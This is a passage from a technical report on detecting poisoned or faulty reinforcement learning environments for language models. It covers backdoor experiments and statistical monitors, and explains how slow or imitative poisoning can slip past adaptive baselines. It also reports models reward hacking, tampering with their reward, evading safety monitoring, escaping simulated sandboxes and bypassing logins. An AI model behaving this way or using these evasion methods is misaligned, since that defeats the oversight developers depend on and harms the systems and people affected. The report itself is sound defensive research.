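A large run collects that many rollouts quickly. Xiaomi's used about 25,000 per step, so it would collect 90,000 in four steps and 430,000 in 17. But the model keeps learning during those steps. If ordinary learning raises the pass rate by 0.1 percentage points per step, it adds 0.4 points in four steps and 1.7 points in 17, which is enough to hide the poison's effect. A CUSUM would have the same problem unless the developer could forecast the pass rate to well within half a point.

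Comparing the run with a clean one removes the drift but adds the variation between runs that differ only in their random choices. Over three such runs, *MLToolBench* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points in final success rates, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found 0.2 to 1.0 points. *What Broke & Why* warns against trusting even a two-point gain from a single run. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a developer would need about 18 runs with the suspect environment and 18 without it for a half-point difference to reach three standard errors.

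Looking only at triggered prompts would be far more efficient. If their pass rate rises from 50% to 100%, the model will pass ten different triggered prompts in a row, which had a probability of about one in a thousand at the old rate. A developer who does not know the trigger could test every phrase that occurs in the prompts. With a million phrases, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement only to 25 passes in a row, and about 5,000 prompts would contain 25 triggered ones. But phrases also mark topics, and the model legitimately learns many topics until it nearly always passes, so the search would flag those too. The search also finds nothing if the poison doesn't change the reward.

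### When wrong answers earn full reward

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a stronger limit for the case of equal rewards. It compares two situations with the same grader, one in which every answer the grader accepts is right and one in which some are wrong. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so any given training record is equally likely in both situations, even if it includes every prompt, response and gradient. An alarm based on that record alone is therefore equally likely to go off in both.

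The proof doesn't apply to a monitor that has other information about which answers are right, such as a person who reads a response and checks the arithmetic. The measures of trait selection described earlier also avoid the limit, because someone supplies a score for the trait.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task where the grader checked only the last two digits of a longer answer. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Someone looking only at the reward curve would have thought the model had learned the task almost perfectly. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the final answers were correct. Checking every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%. The checks in this experiment were always accurate,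 but human reviewers would make mistakes.

### A backdoor from 200 training prompts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids attacks that poison preference data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to them because it uses no outside preference labels. The prompts can still come from outside.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or programming problems, an average of about 2%. They did not alter the grader. On the poisoned prompts, it ended up rewarding responses that complied with a harmful request and not those that refused. They trained five models with and without the poison, separately for each subject. These are the averages over the three subjects:

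| Model | Task score, clean | Task score, poisoned | Harmful with trigger, clean | Harmful with trigger, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.3% | 46.9% | 13.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5% | 48.5% | 15.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.8% | 52.7% | 11.0% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 21.4% | 25.8% | 69.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 34.7% | 34.9% | 11.2% | 75.0% |

A harmful request counts as successful here if at least one of eight attempts produced a harmful answer, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. In the 15 pairs of runs, the poison changed the task score by −0.4 to +1.4 points. Without the trigger, scores on safety tests changed by at most 0.6 points.

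Guo and colleagues saw no significant deviation in the overall reward or in the randomness of the model's output during training. This is consistent with the bound. About 2% of the prompts were poisoned, so they could have moved the average reward by only about two points even if their pass rate had gone from 0% to 100%. Across the training set sizes they tested, the attack depended on the number of poisoned prompts and hardly at all on their share. If that also holds in much larger runs, an attack with 200 poisoned prompts among 100,000 could work while shifting the average reward by at most 0.2 points.

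The effect of the poisoning was visible when Guo and colleagues plotted the poisoned prompts separately. The standard deviation of rewards on those prompts fell during training, presumably because the model gave more of the harmful answers that earned reward, which raised the pass rate towards 100%.

If all 200 prompts had come from one supplier, that supplier's curve would probably have shown this rise. With eight attempts per prompt, each pass through the data gives 1,600 rollouts. A rise from 50% to 80% would exceed eight standard errors even if all eight attempts at a prompt always passed or failed together. But the curve would not have looked wrong, because every environment that the model learns shows such a rise. The prompts might have looked wrong, since Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is long, which makes it easier to detect for someone looking for it.

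### Harmless training that strengthens a backdoor

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a weak backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The backdoor made the model occasionally ask an outside server controlled by the attacker for the answer to a task. The server returned correct answers, so asking it earned more reward than trying to solve the task. The reinforcement learning tasks, grader and training algorithm were all clean.

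Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in at most 0.2% of responses. Afterwards they did so in 40% to 98% of responses to training prompts and 13% to 30% of responses to prompts from other datasets. A version of the backdoor that needed a trigger also grew stronger, and the models rarely or never contacted the server without the trigger. When the planted behaviour was too weak, 600 steps of the same training did not amplify it.

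The reward curve does change in this case. In one Qwen run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% within 144 steps, while the share of responses that contacted the server rose from 2% to 97%. The rise in accuracy looks like successful learning on a chart. Comparing environments would not help much, because the same backdoor can raise the pass rate wherever the server's answers are better than the model's. Removing the environment with the largest jump would therefore not remove the cause.

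Lai and colleagues report a possible early sign in another Qwen run. Responses that contacted the server began to earn higher advantages at around step 80, but their share began to rise only at around step 160. However, Lai and colleagues also report that the model never contacted the server in the first 144 steps. If so, there were no such responses to compare at step 80. Even if the sign is real, a developer would have to know which responses to count to detect it.

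Transcripts contain the requests to the server, but general-purpose checks mostly missed them. Claude Haiku, reviewing a 1% sample as an auditor, flagged 22 responses, only one of them correctly. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses, and none of the 13 contacted the server. Lai and colleagues expect that a reviewer looking for unusual tool use would probably notice the requests.

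The server could also teach habits that earned no reward. When its replies included insecure code alongside the correct answers, the share of Qwen3-8B's programs that were insecure rose from 6% to 72% on new coding prompts, counting only responses written without the server's help. In a control model without the backdoor, the share stayed at 2%. The grader rewarded the correct answers, which also reinforced the insecure code in the same responses.

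Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that a strong backdoor can survive reinforcement learning without becoming stronger. They used poisoned examples to train an agent to leak user data when a trigger appeared, then gave it GRPO training on 200 clean customer-service tasks. The agent's task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its leak rate when the trigger was present went from 99.7% to 99.6%. None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so the records of this stage probably contained no trace of the backdoor.

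### Attacks that leave other traces

Some poisons do lower the reward, often because the planted behaviour interferes with the task. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied training in which several participants generate responses and share them, and a quarter of the responses are malicious. This gives an attacker more power than an environment supplier has. They tried four attacks:

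- Teaching the models to use the attacker's code library clearly lowered the average reward.
- Teaching them to insert an irrelevant phrase lowered it slightly.
- Teaching them a false sum reduced accuracy on questions that required that sum.
- Teaching them to write needlessly long answers more than doubled response length. Blagoev and colleagues mention no drop in reward.

The paper advises against discarding responses with unusual rewards, because early in training a model depends on its few lucky successes. A second model that read each response stopped the first two attacks completely. The models being trained learned the false sum but later unlearned it. The long answers got past the second model because they were correct.

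In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments with web agents, the effect on task success depended on what the backdoor made the agent do. Agents that leaked data could still finish their tasks, but agents trained to visit the attacker's website completed only 5% of theirs. Every task in these tests contained the trigger. If only 0.5% of tasks had contained it, the overall success rate would hardly have changed.

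Experiments with games and robots show that an attacker can poison an agent without controlling the reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, built a malicious simulator that neither saw nor altered rewards. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best strategy in the poisoned simulator is also a best strategy in the clean one. In three simulated robot tasks, the agents took the attacker's chosen action at least 92% of the time when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, their average scores were within about one standard deviation (across runs) of those of unpoisoned agents. An older attack that altered rewards cut the score on one of these tasks from 1,736 to 604. These scores were measured after training, so they don't show whether the reward curves differed during training.

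Bad data can also raise the reward. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers earned an average reward 149% higher than one trained on correct answers. The wrong answers were ones the model tended to give, so it matched them easily. The experiment studied data quality rather than an attack, but a supplier could deliver such answers deliberately or by mistake.

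### Where each poison can be seen

The table sorts the experiments by the least detailed record in which the poison is visible. The last row is for cases where detecting the poison requires outside information, such as the trigger or the right answers, even with a complete training record.

| Visible in | Language models: faulty prompts, answers or graders | Language models: poison from elsewhere | Games and robots |
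|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Wrong reference answers (not an attack) | Blagoev and colleagues: code library, irrelevant phrase; Lai and colleagues: outside server, though it looks like learning | Older attack that altered rewards |
| Only variance, subgroups or response length | Guo and colleagues: harmful answers | Blagoev and colleagues: false sum, long answers; Boisvert and colleagues: visits to the attacker's website | No evidence |
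| Only transcripts or behaviour tests | Moya and colleagues: partly checked answers | Lai and colleagues: insecure code; Boisvert and colleagues: data leaks learned from poisoned examples | Rathbun and colleagues: malicious simulator |
| No training record | Proof by Moya and colleagues, but no experiment | Boisvert and colleagues: data leaks that survived clean training | No evidence |

Several placements are uncertain. Rathbun and colleagues tested agents after training, so their attack might have affected the variance of rewards during training. The false sum is in the second row because of a test on held-out questions, not because anyone noticed it in the training rewards. None of these studies reports running a change-point detector or a peer comparison on its reward records, so the first two rows list poisons that such methods might catch.

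## Slow or imitative poisoning: how much influence a detector can bound

A supplier who poisons an environment may know that the laboratory monitors reward curves. In computer security, attackers have defeated anomaly detectors by imitating normal behaviour. A laboratory therefore can't assume that every attack will trigger an alarm, but it can work out how much an attack could achieve without triggering one.

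Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compare detectors by the most damage per minute that an attacker who knows the detector can do without triggering it, plotted against the average time between false alarms. On a room-sized water treatment plant, a CUSUM with a false alarm every 170 minutes kept the attacker from overflowing a tank. A test that judged each reading separately prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. *Sequential Methods to Detect Material Losses* (1988) applies a similar criterion to nuclear material, choosing a test to minimise the largest expected amount that someone could divert.

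Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off for training environments, so the figures for environments below are calculations.

### What a threshold guarantees

Suppose an environment's pass rate rises from p to p + δ and stays there. If δ is small, each rollout supplies about δ²/(2p(1 − p)) nats of evidence. By Lorden's formula, a CUSUM tuned to that shift then needs about

rollouts before the alarm ≈ 2p(1 − p) × ln(average run length) / δ²

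A share δ of these rollouts earn a reward that they would not have earned before the shift, so

excess rewarded rollouts ≈ 2p(1 − p) × ln(average run length) / δ

With p at 30%, 64 rollouts per step and one false alarm per million steps, the formulas give:

| Rise in pass rate | Rollouts before the alarm | Training steps | Excess rewarded rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 145 | 2 | 29 |
| 10 points | 580 | 9 | 58 |
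| 5 points | 2,300 | 36 | 116 |
| 2 points | 14,500 | 227 | 290 |
| 1 point | 58,000 | 907 | 580 |

A shift one tenth as large takes 100 times as many rollouts to detect, and by then it has produced ten times as many excess rewards. Lowering the threshold helps only a little, since allowing a false alarm every thousand steps instead of every million halves the values in the last column.

The length of the run limits the total number of excess rewards. If a run gives the environment N rollouts, a constant shift of δ per rollout that is too small to detect before the run ends adds δN excess rewards. For the settings in the table, the worst such shift adds about √(5.8 × N), or roughly 610 in a run of 1,000 steps.

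These figures assume independent rollouts and a known baseline. If differences between tasks make the variance 5.5 times as large, as in the earlier CUSUM example, the 29 becomes 160 and the 290 becomes 1,600. Forecast errors matter more. A two-point shift within the forecast's margin of error may never trigger the alarm, and over 1,000 steps it adds 1,280 excess rewards. Urbina and colleagues also found that more accurate predictions slow an undetected attacker. With their best model of the plant's chemistry, the attacker needed over five minutes to make the water damagingly acidic, compared with under three minutes with two weaker models. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely.

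Limiting excess rewards does not limit harm, because some poisons leave the pass rate unchanged and so produce no excess. Even when there is an excess, nobody has shown that 290 rewarded rollouts are too few to teach a harmful behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 50 to 90 poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning were enough for an attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, though these numbers may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

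### Baselines that absorb a gradual change

The limit disappears if the monitor keeps updating its baseline from the rewards it is checking. A common rule moves the baseline a fraction α of the way towards each new pass rate:

new baseline = old baseline + α × (pass rate − old baseline)

If the pass rate climbs by s per step, the baseline falls behind at first, then climbs at the same speed. The gap between them then stays at s/α, however long the climb lasts.

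For example, suppose α is 0.1 and the pass rate rises by 0.05 percentage points per step. Over 1,000 steps it climbs from 30% to 80%, but the gap between the pass rate and its baseline never exceeds half a point. A CUSUM tuned to a five-point shift accumulates evidence only when the gap exceeds about 2.5 points, so it would very probably raise no alarm. With 64 rollouts per step, the climb adds about 16,000 rewarded rollouts. The developer wants the baseline to absorb such a climb if it comes from honest learning, but the baseline equally absorbs cheating that spreads at the same speed.

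Brillman, Burr and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints*, measured how much adapting forecasts to recent data reduced outbreak detection at a hospital in Albuquerque. They added simulated outbreaks of one to ten days to a year of records. A CUSUM detected 46% of them when its forecasts came from eight years of earlier data, but only 21% when the forecasts were also adjusted for recent errors. The adjusted forecasts treated the first days of an outbreak as normal and so underestimated the rest. Part of the difference may be spurious, because a late flu season was already pushing up the unadjusted CUSUM score that year.

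One remedy is to leave a gap between the baseline data and the data under test. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) uses a lagged moving average for this reason. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes control charts with a 50-day baseline that ends ten days before the day under test. Its method also removes suspected outbreaks from the baseline, but a filter can't remove a change too small to look suspicious.

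In the example above, a lag of 50 steps would widen the gap from half a point to about three points, enough for the CUSUM to accumulate evidence. Legitimate learning at that speed would also trigger it, and a climb half as fast would still go undetected. A lag therefore limits how fast the pass rate can change without triggering the detector, whatever the cause of the change.

### When reward poisoning can succeed at all

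Some learning problems may resist poisoned rewards even if nobody detects the poisoning. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens in linear Markov decision processes. In these models, a list of numbers, called features, describes each action in each state, and the expected reward and the probability of reaching each next state are both linear in the features.

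The attacker can change the rewards the agent observes, and wants the agent to follow a target policy, which specifies an action for every state. The attack counts as successful if the share of episodes in which the agent departs from the target shrinks toward zero and the total change in rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The agent must use a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average reward approaches the best possible.

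The test considers alternative rewards that are also linear in the features, stay within a size limit and leave the target actions' rewards unchanged. It finds the largest margin, ε, by which such rewards can make each target action better than every other action in all the states the target policy reaches. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. If ε is positive, the attack is feasible. If it is zero or negative, the problem is intrinsically robust, and making even a standard algorithm follow the target policy requires changes that grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

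Poisoning cannot make a target action better than every other action if each episode has one action, reward is linear in the features, and the target's features are the average of two other actions' features. The target's reward is then the average of the other two rewards, so it cannot exceed both. If every action has separate features, no such constraint protects the agent.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks, using linear approximations learned by a neural network. The agent adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted that an attack was feasible, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases where it predicted robustness. But the same task could come out as robust in one approximation and attackable in another, and they say there may be no guarantee for the original, non-linear task.

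Language-model training is even further from the theory. Its rewards are not linear in a known set of features, and GRPO lacks a no-regret guarantee. The theory counts every change an attacker makes to a true reward, but a supplier writes the grader and so decides what the reward is. A grader can also score each response separately, which resembles the unprotected case more than the robust one. The theory covers attacks that control the agent in every state the target policy reaches, while a backdoor needs to work on only a few prompts. A laboratory could not use this test to certify an environment as safe.

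### Longer memory

Small shifts are easier to detect if the monitor adds up evidence over a longer period. Nuclear inspectors do this when they compare the plutonium entering and leaving a plant with the amount in stock. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (2015) considers a loss 3.3 times as large as the standard deviation of the measurement error, with about one false alarm every 20 years:

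| Pattern of loss | Annual test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Within one accounting period | 95% | 99% |
| Spread over 12 months in two accounting years | 75% | 79% |

A moving 12-month total detects the slow loss 95% of the time, but only because 12 months happens to match the length of the loss. Inspectors would not know that length in advance, and a total over a year or more can raise an alarm long after the loss began.

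Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012), in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, recommend running two CUSUMs, one tuned to abrupt losses and one to slow ones. Their simulations also show that how a monitor pools its data affects which losses it detects. With a 5% false alarm rate, a test on 19 measurements detected a large loss from one tank 85% of the time, while a test on the three overall material balances detected it 50% of the time. When a very large loss was spread over all the tanks, the test on 19 measurements detected it 32% of the time and the test on the balances 95%.

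Pooling by supplier could have a similar benefit. If 40 environments from one supplier each shift by two points, 40 separate CUSUMs allow about 11,600 excess rewards in total before raising alarms. One CUSUM on the pooled rollouts allows about 290, if the environments' forecast errors are independent.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that if a rule for combining gradients ignores who sent which gradient in earlier rounds, a minority of bad contributors can hide a small, persistent bias in the noise, and some error remains however long training continues. The paper's remedy is to average each contributor's gradients over time before combining them. With a weight of 0.99 on the previous average, a constant bias of 0.3 standard deviations of the noise in a single gradient becomes 4.2 standard deviations of the noise in the average,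 because averaging cancels most of the noise.

The proof that this works assumes that the same contributors are bad throughout and that the honest ones all draw on the same kind of data. The second assumption does not hold for training environments, which draw on different kinds of data.

### Reference tasks and random audits

A laboratory can also forecast honest performance from tasks that no supplier controls. It would write a fixed set of reference tasks with trusted graders, never train on them, and run the current model on them periodically. Unlike with an adapting baseline, rewards from a supplier's environments could not directly alter the forecast.

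At a pass rate of 30%, a two-point change from a known value equals three standard errors with about 4,700 independent rollouts. In a run the size of Xiaomi's, with about 25,000 rollouts per step, running that many every 50 steps would use 0.4% of the rollouts. Writing good reference tasks for every task family would probably cost more than running them. The forecast would also be wrong whenever the model learned something useful that the reference tasks did not require.

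Random audits don't need a forecast. Suppose reviewers read a random share q of all rollouts and recognise the unwanted behaviour with probability r when they see it. Then

average number of bad rollouts up to the first one caught = 1 / (q × r)

If reviewers read one rollout in 200 and recognise 90% of the bad ones they read, the first bad rollout they catch will be, on average, the 222nd. Unlike the limit from CUSUM, this number does not depend on δ, so an attacker gains nothing by poisoning slowly. It also counts bad rollouts that leave the pass rate unchanged.

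For an environment with 64 rollouts per step, auditing a run of 1,000 steps would require 320 readings, or about 27 hours at five minutes each. With thousands of environments, a language model would have to do most of the reading. Claude Haiku's poor results in the backdoor experiment by Lai and colleagues suggest that r could then be much lower. If reviewers do not recognise the behaviour at all, r is zero and the audit sets no limit on influence.

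### Caps on one supplier's share

A cap on a supplier's share of training episodes limits its influence even when nothing is detected. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary that controls rewards and state changes in a share ε of episodes. It proves that for any algorithm there is a problem in which, with a probability of at least one in four, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at least ε/2 of the maximum possible reward. On such a problem, a supplier capped at 10% of episodes could still cause a shortfall of at least 5% of that maximum.

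They also proved that one standard method, natural policy gradient, keeps the shortfall to the order of √ε if the corrupted rewards are bounded, as pass/fail rewards are. Cutting a supplier's share from 4% to 1% would then halve this bound. The proof assumes that expected future rewards are linear in known features. The bound applies to average reward, which a backdoor on rare prompts may barely affect.

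For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training set, as Guo and colleagues found. In the fine-tuning experiments, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Capping each supplier at 1% of the larger set would still allow 1,000 examples from one supplier.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A model instructed to answer in German had written the lists in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without that name, it answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59%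 when 30% were poisoned and was absent when none or all were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists give the model a contrast, so that it associates German with the name instead of with the task. They found a smaller effect with examples of reward hacking whose prompts included an explicit instruction to hack. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 7% to 16%. All of these experiments used supervised learning, so it is unknown whether dilution has the same effect in reinforcement learning.

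If it does, a lower share could make some poisons more effective, and a test run on one supplier's environments alone could miss them. A laboratory would have to test the supplier's environments as part of the full mix, which costs more. It could also cap the number of rollouts from each supplier instead of the share, since the German backdoor needed a minimum number of poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data. But a fixed number becomes a smaller share of the run as the run grows, so the laboratory would need more suppliers and would learn less from the good ones. It would also have to verify that suppliers with different names are separate companies.

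## Deliberate poisoning or ordinary defect: what a flagged curve can show

A flagged reward curve rarely shows whether someone planted a flaw or made a mistake, because the curve can look the same either way. To judge intent, a laboratory needs evidence that is more likely if the flaw is deliberate than if it is accidental, and it has to account for how rare deliberate flaws probably are.

### How much evidence a finding of intent needs

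Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of intent after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the flaw is deliberate / probability if it is accidental

Suppose one in 100 faulty environments was deliberately poisoned, about the proportion in the earlier example with 500 ordinary defects and five poisoned environments. The odds of poisoning are then 1 to 99, so the evidence has to be 99 times as likely under poisoning as under an ordinary defect to make the two explanations equally probable.

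| Share of faulty environments that are deliberate | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 99 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Nobody appears to have published the real share, and the table shows how much depends on it.

If deliberate and accidental flaws produce reward jumps equally often, a jump has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of intent, however large it is. A jump may even be evidence against intent, since the backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted had almost no effect on training performance. Suppose 1% of faulty environments are deliberately flawed, and that 30% of deliberate flaws cause a visible jump, compared with 90% of accidental ones. The probability of intent is then about 0.3% for a faulty environment with a jump and about 7% for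 one without.

Even a tiny p-value is evidence only against chance, so it doesn't rule out carelessness. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a 2022 report for the Royal Statistical Society by Green, Gill and colleagues, describes the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse. An epidemiologist put the chance of so many cardiac arrests among her patients at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the statistics showed she was present but did not connect her to a crime.

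An expert told a Dutch court that the chance of so many deaths during the shifts of Lucia de Berk, a nurse, was one in 342 million. He got that figure by multiplying p-values from three hospitals, which is not a valid way to combine them. If a laboratory did the same for 20 sound environments, each with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5, the product would be about one in a million. Later analysis suggested that the chance in de Berk's case may have been as high as one in 25, and a court acquitted her in 2010, seven years after her first conviction.

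### Evidence and its innocent explanations

Harold Shipman was convicted on evidence other than his high death rate. Police investigated him in 1998 and found too little evidence to charge him. They later learned that someone had altered patients' wills to leave him their assets, and that he had changed medical records to make healthy patients look ill. Such evidence hardly ever turns up against innocent doctors, so its likelihood ratio was very high.

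Comparable evidence about an environment is harder to find. Nobody appears to have measured likelihood ratios for the kinds of evidence below, so the weight given to each is a matter of judgement.

If the same flaw appears in 40 of a supplier's environments, the supplier may have copied one faulty template 40 times, in which case the laboratory should count it as one mistake. Separate makers also make the same mistake independently. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a leak of future git history in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, which they also found in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench. Bad scoring can also affect a whole set of tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent got full marks on six of the eight benchmarks without solving a task. A single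 strange flaw in one of 40 otherwise careful environments would be somewhat more suspicious, though one tired employee could also explain it.

A model may learn an exploit in one supplier's environment and then use it in others, so finding the same exploit across several suppliers does not by itself show coordination. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured how far hacking spreads between domains. Training a model only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

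The exploit may also come from outside reinforcement learning, like the backdoor that Lai and colleagues planted during fine-tuning. A laboratory that blamed the environment with the biggest jump would then accuse an innocent supplier. To check, the laboratory could train an earlier copy of the model on the suspect environment alone. If the exploit does not appear in several such runs, it probably came from elsewhere.

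A jump just after a new version of an environment is good evidence that the release caused it, but doesn't show whether the supplier intended it. Suppose a supplier releases a version every 100 training steps. An unrelated jump has a 5% chance of falling within five steps after a release, so a jump in that window is up to 20 times as likely if the release caused it. But a careless release and a malicious one produce the same timing. In one English neonatal ward, the timing of a rise in deaths was evidence against misconduct. A statistician identified the date of the rise, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the ward changed its supplier of milk formula.

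Behaviour that helps an outsider and isn't needed for reward is stronger evidence of deliberate poisoning. Lai and colleagues used their outside server to send the model a request to copy a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers, into its answers. On 103 new questions about which printer to buy, mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of Creality, the brand the model had favoured before, fell from 64% to 21%. The grading criteria gave no reason to reward either brand. But an attacker can avoid this test by arranging for the behaviour that helps them to be rewarded. The same server, for example, collected the prompts that the model sent it, and sending them led to reward.

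Models also do things that look like an intruder's work when nobody has planted anything:

- Lai and colleagues mention ROME, an agent from Alibaba that spontaneously opened a hidden connection to an outside machine during training and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.
- Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords and bypassed logins in some computer-use tasks. Flaws in those tasks had made the intended solution unavailable.
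- In tests by Ghosh, Claude models opened another service's secrets file in 11 of 24 attempts at replacing a leaked key, because they searched the whole repository for that key. When he restated the rule at that step of the instructions, the count fell to zero.

The laboratory therefore has to find out who benefited and how the model came to help them. An outside address that belongs to a real person and is hidden in the environment's files would be hard to explain innocently.

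Code history is the closest equivalent to Shipman's altered records. A change described as "formatting" would be suspicious if it made the grader accept any answer containing a rare phrase, as would a change that quietly restored a leak the supplier had already fixed. Innocent explanations include a forgotten debugging shortcut, a badly merged file, or code that a language model wrote and nobody read. Even a clearly malicious change might come from someone who had stolen an employee's password. Because the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history, the laboratory should keep its own copy of every delivery.

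Several findings can together make a case for deliberate poisoning that none makes alone. If the prior odds of poisoning are 1 to 99, two independent findings that are each ten times as likely under deliberate poisoning as under an ordinary defect bring the odds to about even. If one rushed employee could account for both findings, they are not independent, and the laboratory can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

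### The harm that accidental flaws can do

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own real environments to see what the model would do without the usual protections. In some of the environments, monitoring had caught a model hacking the reward in at least one real training run. In the others, reviewers had found that hacking was possible. Anthropic treats these flaws as defects and does not suggest that anyone planted them.

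The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to do harm to get them. Anthropic tested it in simulations, where another language model produced the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and other organisations. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

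Anthropic later gave figures for one simulation, a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The model had to find a secret, which it could do only by stealing administrator credentials, uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and using a leaked access token to read private data. Anthropic made the exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness instead of skill. The model trained to hack, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, attacked in 38% of runs, with an error range of roughly 26% to 52%, while eight production models never attacked.

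These results do not show how much harm one faulty environment does, because the training concentrated on environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable. A production run mixes faulty environments with many sound ones. Other work also suggests that harm can arise without anyone intending it. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes in four test games without being told to. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack production coding environments became more broadly misaligned.

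A laboratory doesn't need a finding of intent before it removes an environment from training. Suppose 64% of flagged environments are faulty, as in one of the earlier examples, and 1% of the faults are deliberate. A flagged environment then has only a 0.6% chance of being poisoned, but the decision to pause it depends on the 64% chance that it is faulty.

### An order of response

HQIP's *Detection and Management of Outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017) sets out a procedure for unusual results in English hospital audits. A result more than two standard deviations from the target is an "alert", and one more than three is an "alarm". The audit team first checks its own data and analysis. It then asks the hospital to identify data errors or give a justifiable explanation, and reviews the reply. The time limits allow up to 60 working days for these steps. The team then confirms the result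 and, for an alarm, informs the regulator.

A training run can't wait that long, and it doesn't have to. A hospital must keep treating patients, but a laboratory can remove one environment from thousands and put it back later if the alarm was false. A sensible order would be:

1. Pause the environment, along with any others that share the suspect code. Save the files, the rollouts and a copy of the model, because a later repair could destroy evidence.
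2. Read transcripts from before and after the jump. MIRI cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Such a rationale reveals how the model justified the exploit, not why the flaw was there.
3. Rerun the scorer on the saved submissions. If the same submission gets a different reward, the grader is unreliable or something interfered with the original score. Then try honest solutions and known cheats. Ghosh's release test requires every honest solution to score 1 and every scripted cheat to score 0.
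4. Compare versions of the environment, using the same saved model. If only the newer version rewards the exploit, read the changes between them.
5. Question the supplier, and check the answer against the saved files.

Green and colleagues recommend temporarily withholding facts that could bias investigators. People reading the transcripts should therefore not know which supplier made the environment or what others suspect. If the early steps turn up something like a hidden outside address, the laboratory should involve its security staff before contacting the supplier, because questioning the supplier would warn an attacker.

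Poolside, an AI developer, handled a real jump in much this way. Over one weekend, during a reinforcement learning run, its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20%, to about 64%. Adams and colleagues at Poolside suspected reward hacking because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. They traced the rise to the leftover git history, removed it, and worked with the benchmark's makers at Scale AI on a fix. This is a rare published case of a sudden rise leading a laboratory to a flaw, although the rise was in a benchmark score rather than a training reward.

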